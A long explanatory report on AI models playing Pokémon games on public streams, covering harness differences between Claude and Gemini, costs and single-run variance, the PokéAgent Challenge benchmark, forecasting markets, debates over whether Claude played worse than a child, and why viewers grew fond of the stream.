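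The friend named no winner and suspected that Gemini's lead on the streams might be a fluke. Claude could not recognize a tree it had to cut, and perhaps Gemini could, though the friend had not tested this. The trials were short and covered only the early game, so they don't show how the models would have done later. Conditions also differed slightly between models. For example, o3 often ignored information in tool call results, so the friend had to present it in a different place. Even a shared harness needs some adapting to each model, and deciding what adaptation is fair takes judgment.

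Zhang ran a cleaner comparison in late 2025, racing the two Geminis on stream in his own harness. He wrote it up in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. By the time Gemini 3 Pro had all sixteen badges and had beaten the game's hidden final opponent, 2.5 Pro had four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, even with one run each, but it isn't evidence about Claude.

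He also answered the criticism of his first harness by removing parts of it. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that Gemini went on to win with progressively weaker harnesses. In about March 2026 it finished Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder, the boulder specialist or the information about which squares were walkable. Gemini could still write its own Python programs to find routes, which Claude could not, but Claude still had its walkable squares marked. This win is the best evidence from the streams that Gemini was ahead of Claude, but Claude finished about two months later, so it supports a much smaller lead than the year between their first wins.

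### Cost, luck and single runs

Nearly all of these results come from one run per model. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs. At the pace of Gemini's second run, ten consecutive playthroughs by one model would take more than five months, and a newer model would probably be out before they were finished. Running them in parallel would be faster but would cost just as much.

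Cost was already a problem for hobbyists. Bradshaw's friend paid about $30 for every 2,000 steps and was reluctant to spend $1,500 on the 50,000 steps that Mt. Moon might take. A commenter in alphabetting's Hacker News thread on the race estimated that Gemini 3 Pro's run through Crystal cost $22,560, by multiplying its 1.88 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) by the price of output. The true figure was probably lower, because most of what a model handles in such a run is input, which is cheaper, but ten runs would still have been expensive.

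Repeating the runs matters because a small accident can delay a run by days. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag had no room for the item it was there to collect. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied greatly between attempts, depending on which way it happened to wander.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

The academics Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) made repeated runs affordable by shortening the game. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, they complained that the streams used different games, harnesses and measures, so nobody could say whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing in 173 hours was better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. Their test has one part for battles and one for speedrunning, or completing a game as fast as possible. The speedrun covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, and has 15 fixed milestones. Agents see the screen and the condition of their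 Pokémon, but get no information about obstacles, items or the state of puzzles.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the organisers ran several models in their own harness and ran the same models in others. Their harness included a pathfinder and specialists for battles and gym puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model in it, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. GPT-5.2 was slower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slower still and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. In harnesses designed for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the agents lost track of their progress.

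This is better evidence for a Gemini lead than anything from the 2025 streams, though it covers only a short stretch of one game. The game also keeps running while a model thinks, which favours fast models. Flash finished sooner than the larger Gemini 3 Pro despite needing more steps. Sonnet 4.5 was also not Anthropic's strongest model.

Sonnet's results also show that a single run is weak evidence. The same model with the same tools reached the end every time, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes, a more than threefold difference. Gemini's improvement from 813 hours to 406.5 was twofold.

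The organisers also held an open competition from July to December 2025. Of the 22 teams with valid entries in the speedrun, six reached the end. The winner, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to copy the scripts and improve on them by trial and error. The resulting system finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. The fastest entry in which a language model played directly took 1 hour 29 minutes. Another team, Deepest, needed only 649 steps, compared with Heatz's 1,608, but came fifth because each step took so long.

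With no harness, the models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. Newer models need much less help. Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both finished FireRed from the screen alone. Fable's run was about an hour shorter than that of the older GPT-5.5, which had a great deal of help. The harness can therefore explain much less of Claude's result, but the comparison still uses only one run from each model.

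## How viewers judged Claude and why they cheered for it

Claude's audience was never large, and its size depended on how the run was going. About a thousand people were in the Twitch chat soon after the launch in February 2025, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI is playing Pokémon on Twitch*, a news story from that week. In late April, when Claude was back in Mt. Moon, TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* counted just over 70 viewers for Claude and just over 100 for Gemini. Around the time of Claude's win in May 2026, about a thousand people were watching late on a Friday night. These counts are from single moments, so they don't show how many people watched in all.

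### What the regulars did

Regular viewers met in the Twitch chat and on a Reddit forum called ClaudePlaysPokemon. They logged the step at which Claude reached each milestone and drew charts comparing one model with the next. Much of what outsiders know about the later runs comes from these tallies. Making the charts took some judgement, because players can do parts of the game in different orders. One viewer plotted the raw counts for Opus 4.7, which showed the model's habit of leaving dungeons half finished more clearly than a tidier chart had.

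Viewers also tried to work out what was wrong with Claude. In March 2025 they shared a paper on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, because the paper described agents falling into "meltdown" loops they couldn't escape. During one early run, the stream's administrator said that some runs are just cursed and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. Later, while Opus 4.5 was playing, viewers regularly declared the run doomed and asked Hershey to step in. Claude would then stumble on the solution, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*.

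There seems to be no study of this audience, though Kirwan (2024) wrote a doctoral thesis on the community around Twitch Plays Pokémon, the 2014 stream. Accounts of Claude's viewers come mostly from Bradshaw, his anonymous friend and a few other devoted followers. Most of them wrote on LessWrong, where people think about AI far more than the average Twitch viewer does, so their opinions may not be typical of the chat.

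### How the forecasts fared

Early forecasts of when Claude would win were much too optimistic. The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) on 11 March 2025. In an early snapshot, when only five people had made forecasts, the median date was 13 July 2025, and the forecasters gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would still be playing at the end of the year. Claude won ten months after that median date. Later in 2025, there were eight forecasters, and the estimate had moved past 31 December, the last date the question covered.

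Following the stream closely didn't necessarily improve forecasts. One forecaster, who had regularly given the others updates and impressions of Claude's progress, later took part of the blame for the error. Forecasters did better on a new Metaculus question for 2026, and from February they mostly expected a win in May or June. This question was easier because Opus 4.5 had already won all eight badges and reached the last cave.

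In the comments on Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, one viewer predicted that an AI would finish Pokémon Red within three months, because companies had barely begun to spend money on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Gemini finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025, so the prediction was roughly right about AI in general, if Gemini's extra tools are allowed. Claude missed the three-month mark by almost a year.

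An early version of the Manifold market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* put the chance at 44%, but only five people had bet, so the figure is weak evidence of what viewers in general expected. Another model did beat the game first within months, and by the time GPT-5 finished Red that August, TechRadar was treating such wins as a question of speed.

A livelier Manifold page, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, covered the run played by Claude Opus 4 and drew bets from 111 people. At one point, bettors gave Claude a 37% chance of a fourth badge and a 24% chance of entering Erika's gym, and neither happened. Other bets were on whether Claude would misspell a Pokémon's name (20%) or buy a Magikarp, a nearly useless fish (15%), and whether Hershey would change the harness to help Claude see the trees it had to cut (18%). When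 the market closed in August, the events that had come true included Claude getting a bicycle, another model winning first and someone called Tumbles being late to pay back a loan.

### Was Claude worse than a six-year-old?

In a March 2025 post, Bradshaw made the best-known argument about what the stream revealed. He wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was playing worse than a six-year-old would. It reasoned well over short stretches, such as battles, but even with its notes, critic and other tools, it had a poor memory and lacked executive function, the ability to set goals, rank them and keep to them.

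He connected this to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that "unhobbling" language models would turn them from good short-term thinkers into capable agents. Bradshaw thought that recent progress, though incredible, was still far from doing this. He didn't rule out human-level AI within two years, but he felt it would take some new paradigm. His friend added that a squirrel has a better grasp of its goals than most language models, so the missing ability could hardly be unique to clever humans.

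The first objection was that children get stuck too. A commenter recalled being eight or nine and unable to leave the room where the game begins, which is as far as Claude 3.0 Sonnet got. The player has to stand on a carpet and press down, and the makers of the remake changed the carpet to make this clearer. Other players mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. One deleted a saved game after all their Pokémon fainted in Mt. Moon, thinking the game was lost. The Information's reporter also got stuck in that cave at age eight.

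Another commenter pointed out that games seem intuitive because their makers test them on people repeatedly until players stop getting stuck. Nobody had tested games this way on language models. A child who is stuck can also ask a parent or a friend for help, which Claude couldn't do.

Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. He thought even a six-year-old who kept at it as long as Claude would do far better. A reader who had played a Pokémon game as a child without knowing English made a similar point. The reader had pressed buttons at random and guessed what they did, which was slow, but after failing five times in similar ways would suspect something was wrong and try something else.

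The comparison with a six-year-old was a guess, because nobody had tested one. One reader wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing without help, but no one seems to have made it. The commenter who had been stuck in the first room eventually conceded that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been fair. Bradshaw was more convincing about what happens once a player is stuck. Children get stuck in the same places, but few would spend 78 hours in Mt. Moon, as Claude did.

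The same commenter also objected to blaming all of Claude's failures on executive function, and preferred to separate memory, vision and executive function. The commenter thought Claude's executive function might even be as good as a human's, but its memory for what it had seen was so bad that it was hard to tell. Later runs partly support this view, since much of the progress came from better notes and better vision. But poor vision doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 so often ignored the switches in Victory Road.

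Claude beat the game fourteen months after Bradshaw's post, while still relying on screenshots, summaries and notes. So beating it didn't require a new paradigm, unless Anthropic introduced one in training without disclosing it. This doesn't settle whether human-level AI needs one.

At the launch, The Information asked whether finishing the game would be a sign that human-level AI had arrived. Na Penn laughed and said, "We'd be a lot closer". Hershey said it would make him question some things. When Claude later won, the regular viewers who wrote about it said Opus 4.7 was smarter than earlier models but not a clear breakthrough.

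By then the comparison had moved on to older children. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similar game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude gets on the stream. In August it judged that this had already happened, mainly because Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed in about 50 hours.

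The author also thought Claude used computation more efficiently than the child. The estimate was about 10^15 operations per second for a child's brain and 4 × 10^11 operations per token for the model, so Fable would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the child. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and Fable had also read the walkthroughs. The 50 hours are better evidence, although nobody had timed ten-year-olds for comparison.

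### Good at programming, stuck in Silph Co.

In late 2025, a programmer on LessWrong wrote that Opus 4.5 could produce a thousand lines of good code in a day with some feedback and review. The programmer was close to an "emotional freakout" about where AI was heading. Few people watching the stream that month would have felt the same, as they saw the same model search Silph Co. for a key it kept walking past.

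The programmer explained that Opus 4.5 does best when it can work from text. It wrote many planning documents, and the programmer read them and made small corrections before it continued. On the stream, Claude also works from files it has written, but it bases them on pictures it often misreads, and nobody corrects the files.

The two jobs therefore differ in at least two ways, and the comparison can't show which matters more. In March 2025, Bradshaw's friend guessed that Claude would be about ten times further through the game if a person gave it some guidance once an hour. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be a useful experiment, as would leaving Claude alone with a large programming project for several weeks. A third difference, raised under Bradshaw's post, is that companies train their models to program, whereas Hershey says nobody trained Claude to play this game.

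Pokémon is therefore a poor measure of a model's general ability. Anyone who judged Opus 4.5 by its weeks in Silph Co. would have badly underestimated it as a programmer. The stream may still be a reasonable guide to whether a new Claude model is better than the last one. Opus 4.5 was the first to get past the Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym, and users had also been calling it a big step forward in other work. That is only one case, though, and Opus 4 had earned no more badges than the model before it.

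Results in other fields show a similar pattern. Planned Obsolescence checked the January forecasts in August 2026 and found that progress was well ahead of expectations in mathematics but only a bit ahead in game playing. An AI had a perfect score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but Planned Obsolescence found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* nevertheless called the stream the best test of underlying progress in language models, because Claude got less help than its rivals. Its author also worried that Anthropic was neglecting vision and might later need it in a hurry. The test's narrowness is an advantage here, because it exposed a weakness in vision that a programmer working in text would rarely notice.

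### The blackout strategy and Gemini's "panic"

People who watched for many hours sometimes understood Claude's behaviour better than reporters did. When Claude made all its Pokémon faint in Mt. Moon, Engadget described this as one of its more novel solutions. A viewer who commented on Bradshaw's post had a less flattering explanation. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. The route runs on both sides of the cave, and Claude decided that it could reach the city from the near side without going through. Whenever it wandered into Mt. Moon, it let its Pokémon faint so that it would wake up outside, then went back to looking for a path that doesn't exist. It did this even when it was making good progress towards the exit.

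Viewers called this the blackout strategy. The commenter thought Claude had almost no chance of realising its mistake. But Claude reached Cerulean City after 69 hours in the area, because the critic noticed that Claude was going in circles and Claude decided to try the cave again.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes a pattern that had occurred often enough for viewers in the Gemini stream's Twitch chat to notice when it was happening. When its Pokémon were low on health or had few moves left, Gemini 2.5 Pro would repeatedly write that it had to heal them or leave the dungeon immediately. The Gemini Team wrote that the model simulates "panic". Gemini's reasoning seemed to get worse at these times. For stretches it stopped using its pathfinder, though it relied on the tool elsewhere.

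Google's evidence is observational. Its report doesn't count these episodes or compare them with calmer play in equally difficult places. Gemini's Pokémon were most likely to be weak deep inside a dungeon, where Gemini would have made more mistakes anyway. The repeated warnings could also have done harm by filling up the text the model was working from. Viewers' reports show that the pattern was easy to see, but they can't show what caused it.

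A programmer who had worked on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, similarly reported that agents under deadline pressure would "freak out" and act less rationally. The behaviour may therefore not be limited to Pokémon, although this report is also an anecdote. Neither account is evidence that a model feels fear. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* went further than Google and called the episodes a breakdown.

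### Why people grew fond of Claude

The stream's page described it as a passion project by someone who "loves Claude and loves Pokémon", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar said the stream exposed the weaknesses of language models but was strangely addictive: "You just want to root for the little guy."

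Much of the appeal was that viewers could read Claude's reasoning. They knew what it was trying to do and could often see the door or tree it had missed. In the early runs, viewers in the chat would guess whether Claude would read its notes, and which part. Despite his criticism, Bradshaw found Claude's good humour charming and wrote that Claude sometimes seemed very close to succeeding.

Claude also gave its Pokémon nicknames. Early on it had a Pikachu called Bolt and a Spearow called Swift, and later it had SPIKE, luna and wings. People on Manifold bet on these Pokémon by name, and those who bet that SPIKE would evolve into a Nidoking won.

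Claude's patience was harder to judge. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* credited much of the run's progress to it, because a person with Claude's weaknesses would have given up long before. But one viewer of the 2025 runs thought Claude's even temper held it back. Claude would write in its notes that it had thoroughly checked a wall and found no way through, then try the same wall again the next time it saw it. Another viewer thought something like boredom might have made it explore more. Bradshaw's friend suggested Claude stayed patient partly because it couldn't remember enough to get bored.

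Many viewers also felt nostalgic. TechRadar's writer found it endearing to watch an AI struggle with a game that so many people had played as children. After Claude's win, one essayist admitted he felt sorry for it and listed the games he had once failed to beat, including one with a puzzle he couldn't solve even with a printed guide.

Viewers could be fond of Claude without believing that it had feelings or intentions. Bradshaw's friend called it "he" and described it as ignoring things, but explained that he didn't think it was choosing to. He thought the model was filtering out whatever seemed irrelevant before it made a decision.

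Some people in the chat were already impatient in the first week, when Claude kept talking to the wrong character in Professor Oak's laboratory. A viewer who had been there longer wrote "Guys chill" and explained that Claude had earlier gone in and out of the building about ten times before working out what to do. Another early viewer followed the channel but got tired of hearing the Viridian Forest music for half an hour at a time. Soap Central's *But what starter does it pick?* reported that people on X joked about which Pokémon Claude would pick first and whether it could beat the superhero One Punch Man.

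GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* approved of showing Claude's reasoning but called the reasoning itself "atrocious". The site's later article on Gemini suggested that pressing buttons at random might be quicker. Bradshaw had to correct a friend who had made a similar claim, because the supposedly random wins had involved some human direction. Truly random play would take an extremely long time. A commenter described one position in the final battles where the fight can go on almost forever, and put the chance of escape at about 1 in 68 quindecillion (a quindecillion is a 1 followed by 48 zeros).

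The regulars' own jokes were usually kinder. Opus 4.5's troubles inspired a song by Kurukkoo, "ClaudePlaysPokemon Elevator Shanty", which got stuck in Bradshaw's head more than once. When Claude reached the Elite Four in May 2026, one follower was surprised at how quickly it got through them. In a caption under a picture of the victory, Bradshaw and his friend told Claude they were still proud of it. They wrote that "we all wanted the AIs to win". They thought other games would make better tests of reasoning, but none had drawn a crowd like this one.
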